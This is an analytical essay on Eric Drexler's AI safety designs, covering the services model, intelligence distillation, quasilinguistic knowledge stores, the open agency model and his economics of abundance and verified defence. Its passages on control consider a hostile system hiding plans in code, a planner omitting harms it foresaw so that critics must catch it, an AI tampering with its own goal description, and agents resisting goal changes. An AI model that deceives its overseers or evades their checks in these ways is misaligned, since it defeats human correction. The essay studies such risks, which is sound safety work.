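An AI system that does design work is also a difficult case for Drexler. Bostrom had warned that even a system that only answers questions could be dangerous if it can model the outside world, make plans and talk to people, because it might use people as unwitting tools. Drexler accepted that a good design system needs all these abilities and that demand for one will be great. He couldn't make it safe by leaving an ability out, so he relied instead on the way design work divides into parts.

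Suppose a town wants a footbridge. The stages in his diagram would handle the request roughly like this:

1. A conversational interface takes in words, sketches and references to earlier bridges, and turns them into an informal description.
2. Another component turns the description into a technical specification, covering matters such as span, load and budget. It goes back and forth with the client until the objectives are clear.
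3. The core of the system proposes designs, simulates them and scores them against the objectives and constraints. Some constraints are ones that nobody stated because everyone takes them for granted, such as room for a wheelchair.
4. A shared library stores new designs in a general form, so that later projects can build on them.
5. Screening, with help from AI, compares the design with its competitors. If it passes, people may build it.
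6. Experience with the finished bridge informs future designs.

A separate process develops and upgrades the design system itself. Drexler pointed out that human engineers organise their work in the same general way. He also repeated that an AGI agent would be no simpler, because "hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away."

People state what they want, correct the specification and choose among the proposals. For that last step, Drexler suggested in sections 25 and 27 that AI systems apply Pareto criteria. An option drops out if another is at least as good in every respect and better in one. Suppose the system offers three bridges:

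| Bridge | Cost | Expected life |
|---|---|---|
| A | £1.0 million | 50 years |
| B | £1.5 million | 100 years |
| C | £1.6 million | 80 years |

Bridge C can be ruled out because B is cheaper and lasts longer. Neither A nor B beats the other on both counts, so the town has to decide. The system doesn't need an estimate of how much the town would pay for an extra year of use, let alone a utility function that covers everything the town cares about.

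AI could also support human oversight by including standard features automatically, dropping options with seriously harmful side effects, and reporting possible failures to users and regulators.

No component in the scheme needs a lasting goal. The interface's task ends once the description is right, and the simulator's ends once it returns a result. Drexler noted that no component has the task of improving its own structure or steering the world towards a preferred state.

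However, the whole system outlasts every project, and the sixth stage keeps reshaping it. If its developers judge it by sales, they will gradually select for bridges that appeal to town councils, even though every component still has a bounded task. Drexler saw this danger and compared it to the drive to produce foods that stimulate appetite regardless of health.

Developers may also not keep the parts as separate as they are in the diagram. Drexler expected even finer divisions in practice, because designing a microchip differs greatly from designing an aircraft structure or a chemical synthesis. But he wrote that the degree of integration would be "a matter of convenience". If one large system is more convenient, developers will have a reason to give up the boundaries that make the parts easy to inspect.

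### Parts with specifications

The factory in *Nanosystems* is another large system made of specialised parts. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, it would take in a solution of small organic molecules and make a one-kilogram product, about 20 centimetres across, in about an hour. The first machines sort and orient the molecules. Mills then join them into standard blocks, and manipulator arms join the blocks into larger and larger components. There are ten stages, and the machines at each stage are bigger and slower than those before.

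Drexler used a car to explain the principle, called convergent assembly. A robot assembles the car from a thousand pieces, smaller robots have assembled each of those from a thousand smaller pieces, and so on. Ten levels would be enough to get from molecules to a car, since 1,000¹⁰ is 10³⁰ and a car contains roughly 10²⁸ atoms.

In the book's main example, the mills pass blocks to the arms once the blocks are a thousandth of a millimetre across. An arm can use any block of the right size and shape, however a mill produced it. In the introduction to the 2019 report, Drexler recommended thinking about AI in the same way, by starting from a desired behaviour and working out how to implement it. Other writers had started from a complex system and tried to predict its behaviour. In both cases, an engineer can replace one part without redesigning the others, as long as the new part meets the old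 specification.

The similarity shows that Drexler approached both subjects as a systems engineer, but it is weak evidence that his idea of AI services came from molecular factories. That link is again an inference, and Drexler himself credited software engineering.

Drexler did not combine the two systems in section 26, but they would fit together well, because one produces designs and the other needs them. Together they would come close to the "genie machine" he warned about in 1986, except that people would approve a design before the factory made it.

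### Options and answers

Farnam Street's *The Difference Between Science And Engineering* quotes Drexler's long comparison of the two fields in *Radical Abundance*. In scientific inquiry, information flows from the physical world to the mind, as observations lead to descriptions and then to theories. In engineering design, it flows the other way, from a concept to a physical product. A second Farnam Street article quotes Drexler's example of the difference this makes. If scientists have three theories about an elephant's ancestry, at least two are wrong, whereas engineers with three workable designs for a car's suspension can choose among them.

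Drexler's advice to ask an AI system for several excellent options and let people choose follows the engineer's side of this contrast, as does the form of his argument about safety. He wrote in *Radical Abundance* that one successful design can validate a concept, however many earlier versions failed. The title of section 26 makes a claim of this kind, that superintelligent systems "can safely provide" design services. Describing a dangerous way to build such a system doesn't refute the claim, which requires only one safe way. Both links to the earlier book are inferred, because Drexler did not present the section as an application of it.

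This reasoning is harder to apply to advanced AI, because a society that has found a safe way to build it still has to worry about people who choose a dangerous way. A car company, by contrast, can ignore bad suspensions once it has found a good one.

### Factories without replicators, intelligence without agents

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology*, partly to correct the fear of grey goo. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) summarized the paper's message: molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with systems that don't copy themselves. This approach goes back to the factory described in *Nanosystems* (1992), and in a 2015 conversation with Open Philanthropy, Drexler still distinguished the manufacturing in that book from the manufacturing in *Engines of Creation*.

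*Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) describes a nanofactory in detail. A single nanoscale fabricator can't build large products, so the factory contains many of them and the machinery to join their output. The paper also covers the factory's power supply, its reliability under radiation damage and the design of its products.

The word "exponential" in the 2004 title refers to factories making more factories. No machine in such a factory can copy itself, but together they can make every part of a second factory, and Phoenix concluded that his design should be able to duplicate itself. If a one-kilogram factory makes a kilogram of machinery an hour, the number of factories can double every hour. After a day there would be 2²⁴ of them, weighing about 17,000 tonnes. This growth could continue only while someone supplied enough power, prepared chemicals and instructions. A fabricator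 removed from the factory would lack these supplies, and couldn't copy itself even with them.

In 2019 Drexler treated AI in much the same way:

| | Manufacturing (2004) | AI (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| What people feared | An assembler that copies itself in the wild | An AGI agent that improves itself |
| What grows instead | A factory, which can make another factory | A collection of services, which can develop better services |
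| What one part does | One step in production | One bounded task |
| The danger that remains | Somebody deliberately builds a replicator | Somebody deliberately builds a dangerous agent, or services combine into one by accident |

The parallel is an inference from the designs, but some of Drexler's wording supports it. In 2015 he said that APM would yield a dangerous product only if someone made one deliberately. In section 28 of the 2019 report, he wrote that if safety need not greatly slow development, unsafe development is "best viewed as a bad-actor risk". He also objected to biological thinking in both fields. Grey goo began as a story about artificial "bacteria", and in the headings of section 5 he wrote that studies of AI have often made "tacitly biological assumptions" and that engineering differs profoundly from evolution.

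The parallel describes well where growth happens, but it is a much weaker argument for safety, because the parts of a factory don't learn. According to *Radical Abundance*, as quoted by Farnam Street, a system is predictable when its parts are well understood and interact in predictable ways, its design includes margins for error, and its modules insulate one another from trouble. AI services can be modular, but the other conditions are harder for them to meet.

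A manipulator arm repeats a known operation on identical molecules. In his 1991 account, Drexler expected each step either to succeed perfectly or to fail completely, with error rates as low as one in a trillion. A trained AI component gets its behaviour from data, and Drexler acknowledges in a section 9 heading of the 2019 report that deep-learning methods "are opaque and may remain so". His conditions allow engineers to establish predictability by testing as well as by calculation, so an opaque component can still be predictable. But tests are most informative when later inputs resemble the ones tested, and the client of a design service can request something nobody has requested before.

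Errors also spread differently in AI systems. *Nanosystems* covers "fail-stop" systems, which halt when something goes wrong, whereas an AI component that misinterprets a request may pass a plausible answer to the next stage.

Margins of safety are another difficulty. In *Radical Abundance*, Drexler wrote that an engineer whose predictions may be wrong by 10 per cent can allow for this by adding a 50 per cent margin. A bridge that has to carry 10 tonnes would then be strong enough for 15. There is no obvious unit for measuring how close a design system is to misunderstanding its client, so developers can't add a margin in the same way. They can limit a system's resources and have rival systems check its work, as Drexler proposed, but they can't readily calculate how much protection this gives.

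Turning an AI service into an agent would also be easier than turning a fabricator into a replicator. The fabricator would need ways to move, feed itself and make all its own parts, which amounts to designing a new machine. The system in section 26 can already model the world, make plans and talk to people. Someone might only have to give it an open-ended objective and let it carry out its own plans.

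### What he left behind

The greatest loss was proof from physics. For example, heat makes the tip of a robot arm jitter, and classical physics gives the typical size of the movement, σ, by the formula

σ² = *k*_B*T* / *k*

where *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is the stiffness of the arm. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre jitters by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. An engineer can therefore judge whether the arm will reach the right atom before anyone knows how to build it. No comparable formula gives the chance that a trained translation system will keep to translation.

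Drexler came closest to such a calculation in section 40 of the 2019 report, where he considered whether a computer performing 10¹⁵ operations per second could exceed the basic functional capacity of a human brain. This comparison resembles the one he made in 1986 between synapses and electronic switches. An answer would bound how much computing power intelligent programs need, but it wouldn't guarantee anything about how they behave.

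Drexler also started from different evidence in his AI work. Phoenix wrote in Nanotechnology Now that exploratory engineering had trouble winning acceptance because scientists can point out a mistake in an engineering calculation, but the conventions of science don't let them accept an applied result that nobody has verified. In AI, Drexler began with services that companies were already selling, so readers could check his description against real products, but he could not use physics to support his predictions.

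Drexler's direction of reasoning also changed. Chapter 16 of *Nanosystems* uses backward chaining, which starts from the advanced factory and works back through simpler systems towards available chemistry. In his 2019 work on AI, he mostly reasoned forwards, from existing tools to what they might become, and offered no blueprint of the finished system.

The most surprising change is in his view of coordination. In *Radical Abundance* he wrote that small independent teams can never design something as complex as a passenger jet, and that even brilliant independent work on a complex product "will reliably produce no results". He had said much the same about molecular manufacturing in his letters to Smalley. Yet in the 2019 report he wrote that many separate groups could together produce general intelligence by improving one another's tools without an overall plan.

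The two views are compatible if an AI component is more useful on its own than a nanotechnology component. Developers can add a better training algorithm to whatever they are building as soon as its inventor releases it, but a molecular conveyor belt has little use until somebody has built the rest of the factory. Drexler did not describe the difference this way, but it would explain why he spent decades calling for a coordinated nanotechnology programme and saw no need for one to make AI more capable.

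## What other AI designs did he propose?

Besides his 2019 services model, Drexler published three designs for advanced AI. In 2015 he proposed separating a system's ability to learn from its knowledge of the world. In 2021 he proposed keeping much of that knowledge outside the system, in a store that many systems share. In 2023 he proposed using separate systems for planning, criticism and action, with people choosing among the plans.

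### Intelligence distillation

The 2015 FHI report *MDL Intelligence Distillation* describes temporary measures people would need if AI began improving itself before anyone could control it. Drexler assumed that nobody would understand the contents of such systems, so he proposed limiting their knowledge.

"MDL" stands for minimum description length, a principle for choosing between explanations of the same data. The best explanation lets you record the data in the fewest bits, counting both the rule and its exceptions. Suppose a 1,000-day weather record has a 1 for each wet day and a 0 for each dry day, and the two alternate except on 10 days. Listing each exception takes 10 bits, which is enough to number 1,024 days.

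| Description | Bits for the rule | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every day | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| "Wet and dry days alternate", plus a list of exceptions | 40 | 10 × 10 = 100 | 140 |
| A complicated rule that fits every day | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The simple rule wins, although the complicated one makes no mistakes.

Drexler applied this preference for brevity to the AI system itself. He imagined an operation in which one AI system rewrites a second to produce a third, and the developers choose what counts as an improvement. If they choose intelligence, repeating the operation gives the intelligence explosion. Drexler suggested choosing size instead. Among all the systems that can pass a broad set of tests after suitable teaching, the operation looks for the shortest:

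minimise L(*A*), provided that *A* passes the tests after teaching

Here L(*A*) is the number of bits needed to describe system *A*. Suppose a method of learning takes 8 million bits and an English dictionary takes 5 million. If the teaching includes English vocabulary, a system without the dictionary passes the same tests with 8 million bits instead of 13 million, so distillation drops the dictionary. The system can't deduce the missing words, because logic doesn't determine which language the people it serves will speak. Nor can it deduce history, most of biology, or the parts of chemistry that depend on the mass of the electron. Mathematics, logic and computer science would roughly cover what remains. As evidence that a learner can start with so little, Drexler cited the human infant, who knows no words but can learn any language.

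A specific plan to act in the outside world must also contain facts about that world, so distillation would tend to remove plans too. Drexler argued that if a hostile system mixed its plans into code that it needs, the distilling system could write new, compact code to do the same job, and nobody would have to understand the old code to throw it away.

Developers would then turn the distilled learner into useful specialists:

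1. They teach separate copies different subjects and control what each one learns, which Drexler called knowledge metering. One copy might study the structures, heat flow and aerodynamics of hypersonic aircraft, but no politics and no human language.
2. They distil each specialist again to remove anything its task doesn't require, which may include the ability to learn.
3. They start every task from the same saved state, so that a specialist can't gradually piece together a picture of the world from its jobs.
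4. They connect the specialists through fixed interfaces. In the appendix, which outlines an early version of the 2019 design system, the components that do the engineering receive only a physical specification.

Distillation works only if developers do it before the system starts resisting them. Drexler assumed that the ability to improve AI would come before dangerous agency, or that developers could return to an earlier, harmless version and try again. The tests also have to reward only the ability to learn. If knowing some physics in advance helped a system pass within its limits on computing time, distillation would keep that knowledge.

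Description length is harder to measure than the example suggests, because no general procedure can find the shortest description of a program. Drexler thought a practical measure might let descriptions refer to a library of ready-made algorithms, including opaque ones. Specifying one of 1,000 algorithms would then add only 10 bits to a description, however much knowledge the algorithm contains, so whoever chose the library's contents would also decide which knowledge the measure leaves out.

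The most serious weakness is that a learner could deduce more than it was taught, and Drexler conceded that it might be extraordinarily hard to judge how much. An AI that specializes in aircraft has to know the strength of gravity and how the air thins with height, which reveals a good deal about the planet. Cockpit dimensions would reveal the size of the planet's inhabitants. He also wrote that these techniques can't ensure safety by themselves, because safe specialists could combine into a system with few limits on its abilities.

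The 2015 report describes no experiment, and no later test of the whole procedure is known. But Drexler pointed out that machine learning already separated learning from knowledge to some extent. An untrained neural network has a short description, and it acquires its knowledge from data that developers choose.

Developers have since moved in the other direction. According to *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay about the 2019 report, training each system from scratch stopped making sense once good performance required about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers now train one model on very broad data and adapt it to each task with relatively little computation. One can infer that this also counts against distillation, because specialists adapted from a broad model start out with the knowledge Drexler wanted to remove. The word "distillation" has also changed its meaning, and now usually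 refers to training a small model to imitate a large one, which passes knowledge on deliberately.

### Quasilinguistic neural representations

By 2019 Drexler had accepted that some safe systems, such as translators, need broad knowledge. His next proposal, about where to keep that knowledge, appeared in a 175-page FHI report, *QNRs* (2021), and a two-page summary, *Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021). In the summary, he complained that large language models write fluently but do not build up reliable knowledge. He wanted machines to be literate in the full sense, able to read, assess what they read, and write things worth keeping.

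He thought human language was a poor medium for this because it grew out of the sounds people make. Quasilinguistic neural representations (QNRs) would replace words with embeddings and grammar with graphs.

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network learns to assign to things so that similar things get similar lists. Real embeddings often have hundreds of numbers, but in a simple example with three, "bridge" could be (0.8, 0.1, 0.3), "footbridge" (0.7, 0.1, 0.4) and "truck" (0.1, 0.9, 0.2). The distance from "bridge" is 0.14 to "footbridge" and 1.07 to "truck", so a search for bridges will also find footbridges. A vector can also have values that match no word, so it can represent one particular bridge, or a face that would be hard to describe in a paragraph.

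A graph is a set of points joined by links. In a QNR, the points carry vectors and the links show how the points are related. In the sentence "The truck hit the bridge and it collapsed," a reader has to work out what "it" refers to, but a QNR would link the collapse directly to the bridge. Vectors also suit neural networks, which learn by making many small adjustments that reduce their errors. A program can adjust a vector slightly but can't do the same to a word.

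Drexler argued that QNRs are strictly more expressive than human language, since vectors can stand for every word, graphs can stand for every grammatical structure, and together they can also express things language can't. This is true, but it only shows what QNRs could represent. He recognised that the stronger claim, that they would work much better in practice, needed a longer argument.

Machines would build a common store of knowledge by translating documents into QNRs, then comparing and merging the results. Suppose one document mentions an iron bridge from the 1890s, and another a wrought-iron bridge on Mill Lane, built in 1894. A program that needs exact matches might treat "iron" and "wrought iron" as different, but one that compares vectors could judge the descriptions compatible and merge them into a fuller one. It could then flag a conflict if a third document gives the date as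 1923.

The scale seemed achievable. Google's translation service was already processing more than 30 trillion words a year, about 100 times as many as the language model GPT-3 was trained on. The shopping site Taobao was searching a billion items by comparing vectors.

Drexler also intended the store to make AI easier to inspect and correct. A language model's knowledge is spread over billions of parameters, so errors in it are hard to find and correct. In a follow-up post, *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, he suggested that people could find and edit individual items in a store, and every system that relied on the store would use the corrected version. The store could also contain models of human law, ethics and preferences for AI systems to consult.

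He did not expect people to be able to read every QNR. Some would translate into ordinary sentences with some loss, and others would need a diagram or a demonstration. In the worst case he thought plausible, people could tell that an item was about humans rather than trees but could understand little of its content. That would be little help to a safety inspector, who needs to know whether an item about humans is a medical record or a plan to deceive people.

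A commenter on the post doubted that a readable store would make the whole system readable. The commenter argued that if a powerful learner benefits from representations that people can't understand, and developers keep these out of the store, it will put them elsewhere in the system. Drexler replied that this assumed a single agent doing all the learning. With many systems, developers could give each one little more capacity than its task needed and leave most knowledge in the store. This would limit how much unreadable knowledge each system held, but he accepted that systems that act or converse skilfully would still need some of their own. In a later comment on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, he wrote that having AI systems explain one another's messages was worth pursuing, but that "it seems unwise to rely on it".

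A store that is easy to correct may also be easy to tamper with. In *QNR Prospects* (2022), a generally favourable review, Bayesian Investor asked what would happen once an AI system could alter the store's description of that system's goal.

Whether anyone has tried QNRs depends on how strictly one defines them. Drexler wrote that they were "arguably" already in use, because they are not sharply distinct from existing methods that use vectors and graphs. That overlap makes the proposal practical to start on but hard to test, since almost any such method could count as a partial success.

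The closest evidence comes from systems that look up passages in an external store by comparing vectors. Around the time of the proposal, DeepMind described one that performed about as well as GPT-3 with a twenty-fifth of the parameters. This supports Drexler's view that a network needn't memorise every fact, but the passages were ordinary text, so it doesn't show that QNRs are a better way to store facts. No known test has used a large shared store written in QNRs. In a comment on *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, a reader who had reviewed the full report still described what QNRs would do "if implemented".

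Drexler returned to machine-held knowledge in a later essay, *Large Knowledge Models*, where he called such models tools for expanding human capabilities. He linked his AI work to nanotechnology himself, writing that the models could reveal what technology makes possible and giving atomically precise fabrication as an example of a possibility that outdated ideas had obscured.

### The open agency model

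Drexler published *The Open Agency Model* in early 2023, when large language models had become the AI systems that most resembled general intelligence. A language model produces many different outputs in response to a prompt, and people discard most of them. Drexler proposed that AI systems likewise produce many different plans for people to choose from, unlike an AGI agent, which might keep its plans secret.

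One of his examples of a suitable task is building a factory, which might go like this:

1. People write a prompt that gives the goal, the budget and any precedents they like, and send it to several planning models.
2. The models produce a variety of plans.
3. Other models compare the plans, predict their results and look for faults. A badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.
4. People choose one of the surviving plans or ask for more.
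5. Separate systems carry out the plan in small steps, each with its own schedule and budget. One might order the steel and do nothing else.
6. Independent monitors report on progress, and people revise the plan.

The bounded tasks and competing critics come from the services model. The main change is that Drexler now described roles that any suitable system could fill. He wrote that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so one very capable model could in principle fill every role. In 2015 he had wanted an AI that designed aircraft to be harmless because it knew nothing about politics, but in 2023 it could know all about politics as long as its job was only to propose an aircraft.

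He explained the advantage of fixed roles about a month later in *Role Architectures*. A public chatbot is vulnerable because it has to behave well whatever anyone types into it. A model that checks invoices receives only invoices and can only approve or query them, so its developers have far less behaviour to get right.

This arrangement would ease several safety problems. People can change a planning model's goal by rewriting its prompt, while an agent may resist changes to its goals. The model's plans have to be explicit because other systems carry them out. People can also correct mistakes as the work goes on, whereas they might have only one chance to set the goals of a dominant agent.

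But an explicit plan can still be dishonest. A planner might describe every step of building the factory and leave out a harmful consequence it had foreseen. The critics are supposed to catch such omissions, which raises the old problem of whether AI systems can police one another. If each of three critics misses a harmful plan 10 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 per cent of the time. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, the figure stays at 10 per cent. Drexler asked for diverse critics, but he also said that one model could fill every role, which makes diversity harder to guarantee. Different prompts may not give copies of a model different blind spots.

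Human choice also takes time, and one reader asked whether an open agency could act quickly enough to stop a hostile AI. Another answered that AI could do most of the evaluation, and guessed that the extra checking would require 10 to 20 times as much hardware. Relying on AI for evaluation would make the agency faster but leave fewer decisions to people. In his Alignment Forum comments, Drexler repeated his 2019 recommendation to build defences early, so that "defense has first move". The idea resembles the active shields of *Engines of Creation*, though that link is an inference.

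Drexler reported no implementation or test of the open agency model, and no known experiment has compared an open agency with a single agent on the same large task. He argued that people already use AI this way on a small scale and that the pattern would scale up. For example, a system suggests trips, the traveller picks one, and the system makes the bookings. But travel is an easy case, because the traveller can judge the options and a bad choice does little damage.

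The closest thing to a large open agency project is Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British research funding agency ARIA. In 2024 davidad, the researcher who wrote the programme's thesis, added a note to *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* saying that he still considered the programme an open agency architecture. But he had published the first draft of his own design in December 2022, about two months before Drexler's post, so the programme is better seen as evidence of interest in the general idea than as a test of Drexler's version.

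## What became of his idea of abundance?

Drexler has long argued that a huge increase in productive capacity could make nearly everyone better off and give rivals less reason to fight. In 2013 he expected molecular factories to provide the increase. By 2018 he expected AI to provide it instead, and in 2024 he called the physical technologies secondary.

### Abundance from molecular factories

In *Radical Abundance* (2013), Drexler based his idea of abundance on atomically precise manufacturing (APM). He imagined factories small enough for a desktop or a garage, which would use less land, fuel and energy than the factories and supply chains they replaced. Barbara Kiser, who reviewed the book for *Nature*, praised its explanations but noted that APM faced political as well as technical challenges.

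In a January 2015 conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy, Drexler explained why he thought goods would be plentiful. His proposed factories would use common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. People in rural Africa with no industry nearby could supply them from local materials, using a chemical processor to extract the elements. A metre-scale factory could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, given enough power and cooling. He guessed that extracting the elements would take five or ten times the theoretical minimum energy, so power would probably run short before raw materials did.

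Drexler also connected abundance with peace. He argued that atomically precise manufacturing (APM) could ease the pressures over resources, climate and economic development that people expected to cause wars this century, and that governments would then have to rethink their national interests. He worried that they would plan for APM with those same conflicts in mind and take needless risks. Judging by their similarity, this is an early form of the argument he later made about AI.

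The same factories could make weapons. In its assessment of atomically precise manufacturing, Open Philanthropy was particularly concerned about new kinds of drones and about centrifuges for enriching uranium. Chris Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that one country might use force to stop another from acquiring the technology. Drexler suggested building factories that could make only a narrow range of products, which would be very difficult to convert to making weapons without tools as capable as an unrestricted factory. But he admitted that existing policy had no effective way to stop a country from developing its own, and he recommended that governments run their programmes openly and cooperate.

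### Paretotopia

In 2018 Drexler gave a talk in London to effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. He described Paretotopia, a future in which large gains leave nearly every party better off, so cooperation serves them all. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018), the transcript of the talk, the abundance comes from AI. R&D automation leads to comprehensive AI services, and one use of those services is fast, highly effective automation of production.

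Drexler never mentioned APM by name. He did include "physics-limited production" among the technologies he considered realistic, which sounds like APM, though that reading is an inference. His difficulty was that the technologies he thought realistic were not ones that policymakers found credible. He therefore suggested discussing a milder version of each:

| What Drexler thought realistic | What policymakers might discuss |
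|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI services | Widespread use of high-end AI |
| Production limited only by physics | Large-scale automation, already a worry because of jobs |
| 10²⁶ watts of power, about a quarter of the Sun's output | Very cheap solar energy, with some used to capture carbon |
| The resources of the solar system | Asteroid mining and more efficient use of materials |
| Complete security through defence | Greater security through defence |

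Policies designed for the milder versions should also suit the stronger ones, because both bring the same kinds of opportunities and risks. Unofficial groups from rival countries could draft agreements for governments to keep as contingency plans, and leaders could adopt them when advances in AI discredited the usual assumptions. In Drexler's view, policy work on APM had to wait until more people believed in the technology. The 2018 strategy avoids that problem, whether or not he intended it to.

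Paretotopia doesn't require equality. Drexler said that the billionaires could stay on top and build starships while the global poor stayed at the bottom with only orbital spacecraft, and he added that he was serious.

### Why a bigger share matters less

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay with the same title as the talk, Drexler (2024) sets out the economics. Two parties each start with half of a fixed stock of resources, so whatever one gains, the other loses. If the total grows, one party can accept an equal split or try to take 90 per cent. The table gives the results as multiples of what each party started with.

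| Total | Equal split | One party takes 90 per cent | What the other has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 1 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 50 per cent growth | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Thousandfold growth | 1,000 | 1,800 | 200 |

After 50 per cent growth, the loser is much poorer than at the start. After thousandfold growth, even the loser is 200 times richer.

Drexler measured the value of resources by their logarithm, so doubling $100,000 is worth as much as doubling $100 million. On that scale, the greedy party gains about two and a half times as much as it would from an equal split if resources grow by 50 per cent, but only 9 per cent more if they grow a thousandfold.

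The logarithm matters less here than it seems to. Ninety per cent is always 1.8 times as much as 50 per cent, so on a logarithmic scale the extra gain from taking the larger share is the same in every row. It looks small in the last row only because the gain from sharing has become so large. Drexler acknowledged a related limit in a footnote. Most people would care much more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about doubling one of $100 million, although both count equally on a logarithmic scale. If leaders feel the same way about national wealth, his case is stronger than his formula suggests, but a government may want resources for purposes that are harder to satisfy than personal consumption.

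Growth also increases what an attacker stands to lose. Drexler argued that anyone who tries to take nearly everything will meet opposition, and that the losses from a war could exceed the value of the extra share.

The following illustration, which is not Drexler's own, shows how this works. Two equal parties each hold 1 unit, and each unit will grow to *G* units if they stay at peace. One of them considers seizing the other's share. If it succeeds, it ends up with 2*G*. If it fails, it loses all the growth and half of its original holding, which leaves it with ½. With logarithmic utility and a probability *p* of failure, the attempt pays if

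(1 − *p*) × log(2*G*) + *p* × log(½) > log(*G*)

which simplifies to *p* < log 2 / log 4*G*. The highest chance of failure at which an attack still pays is therefore:

| Growth | Logarithmic utility | Linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 67% |
| Tenfold | 19% | 51% |
| Hundredfold | 12% | 50% |
| Thousandfold | 8% | 50% |

With hundredfold growth and logarithmic utility, an attacker needs to be about 88 per cent sure of success. With linear utility, which values every unit equally, the threshold falls only from about 67 to 50 per cent. The conclusion therefore depends on diminishing returns. An AGI agent that wanted as many mathematical proofs as possible, and could always turn more resources into more proofs, would be almost as willing to gamble in a rich world as in a poor one.

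The result also depends on a failed attacker losing the growth. If it kept half of its enlarged share instead, the limit with logarithmic utility would stay at 50 per cent however much the economy grew. The argument works best for wars that would destroy the growing economy, and Drexler's example of a possible loss is global destruction. It gives little reason to avoid a limited war whose losses are proportional to wealth.

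At the world economy's typical growth rate of about 3.5 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes about 200 years. Drexler stressed that leaders must in effect face a single decision about the whole expansion. If they look only one year ahead, the limit in the illustration is still 49 per cent at 3.5 per cent growth, and it would fall only to 33 per cent even if the economy doubled every year. AI would therefore have to bring rapid growth, and leaders would have to believe in that growth before it arrived.

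### Status, power and the chance to dominate

Some things stay scarce however much an economy produces. If people care about being richer than their neighbours, growth can't satisfy all of them. Drexler replied that everyone could at least have a high standard of living, even if the ratios of wealth stayed the same. He conceded that the desire for power over others "remains problematic" and treated it as part of the wider problem of security.

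He took up that problem in two essays published in May 2025. Drexler (2025), in *Coercive Cooperation*, gave illustrative payoffs for two great powers, each choosing between cooperation and domination:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **State cooperates** | 95 for each | −100 for the state, 100 for the rival |
| **State seeks domination** | 100 for the state, −100 for the rival | Unknown for both, possibly as good as 100 or as bad as −100 |

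Drexler wrote that informed, rational states with confidence in each other would cooperate, but his numbers alone don't support this. If the rival cooperates, a state gets 100 by seeking domination and only 95 by cooperating. If the rival seeks domination, a state that cooperates is sure to lose. His conclusion follows only if a bid for domination might fail. On his figures, a 2.5 per cent chance of ending up with −100 is enough to cancel the advantage.

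The gap is only 5 points because of Drexler's argument about abundance. He acknowledged in a footnote that it might undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or of recovering sacred national soil. For a government that cares enough about these things, the gap could be very wide, and abundance would do little to narrow it.

### Defence and verification

Drexler proposed to counter the danger of domination by making attempts at it fail. He drew on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that rivals are safest when defence has the advantage over attack and each side can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Drexler thought advanced AI could help with both, by designing defensive systems, getting them built in huge numbers and checking what they can do. He added that advanced AI "properly positioned, can thwart anything." For example, AI might be unable to stop an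 engineered pandemic once it had begun, but it could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and prevent anyone from making the organism.

The hard part is deploying the AI where it is needed. Monitoring every laboratory that synthesises genes would require wide cooperation between governments, which the defences are themselves meant to make possible. Drexler also recognised that so much power to intervene suggests a dystopia. His 1986 plan for active shields relied on a single leading force to build the defences first, but he now wants rivals to deploy them together and inspect one another's systems.

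He proposed structured transparency for the inspections, which means controlling exactly what information each side gets. *Security without dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) lists methods such as removing sensitive details, filtering the questions an inspector can ask and limiting how often they can ask. An inspector might confirm that an interceptor can't reach the other country's territory, for instance, without learning how its guidance system works.

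A narrower kind of verification may be closer to practical use. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a proposal for the United States and China to move nearly all their AI chips to licensed data centres and let each other's auditors inspect them. The post estimates that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready, though its author had recently recommended grants to organisations developing it. Checking how a rival uses its chips is probably easier than checking the limits of an unfamiliar weapon.

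### Planning under uncertainty

Drexler argued against an arms race because neither side can know whether it is winning. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), he pointed out that new algorithms keep changing how much computing power AI needs, and that spies may already have a rival's secrets. He cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that penetrated critical American infrastructure and went undetected for years.

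Certainty might be worse, because a state convinced it was losing might strike while it still could. One option he described is a nuclear explosion high above the sea, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck data centres for hundreds of kilometres inland without directly harming anyone. The state's leaders might gamble that the other side would reply in kind and go no further.

He thought the long-term capabilities of AI were easier to predict than next year's, because some depend on others. He expected them in roughly this order:

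1. AI quickly produces software with mathematical proofs that it is secure.
2. Trustworthy software makes structured transparency possible.
3. AI expands manufacturing enormously.
4. People use that capacity to design, deploy and adapt new systems on a large scale.
5. Countries deploy overwhelming defences that others can verify.

This order is a problem for the transition because the defences come last. The factories of the third step could make offensive weapons well before anyone had finished the defensive ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, warns that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. The dangers it names include new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI and races to grab resources beyond Earth. Such a race would undercut Drexler's case for peace, because growth would give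 rivals something new to fight over.

In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (Drexler, 2024), he replied that countries could go on competing in the near term, provided they had plans to switch to verifiable defence later. They could start with small joint projects on verification and safety standards. Later, they could use the factories and expertise built up in the arms race for defence, which would also keep military contractors in business. This makes the proposal easier for governments to accept, but it works only if the race doesn't end in disaster first and the leading country agrees to stop.

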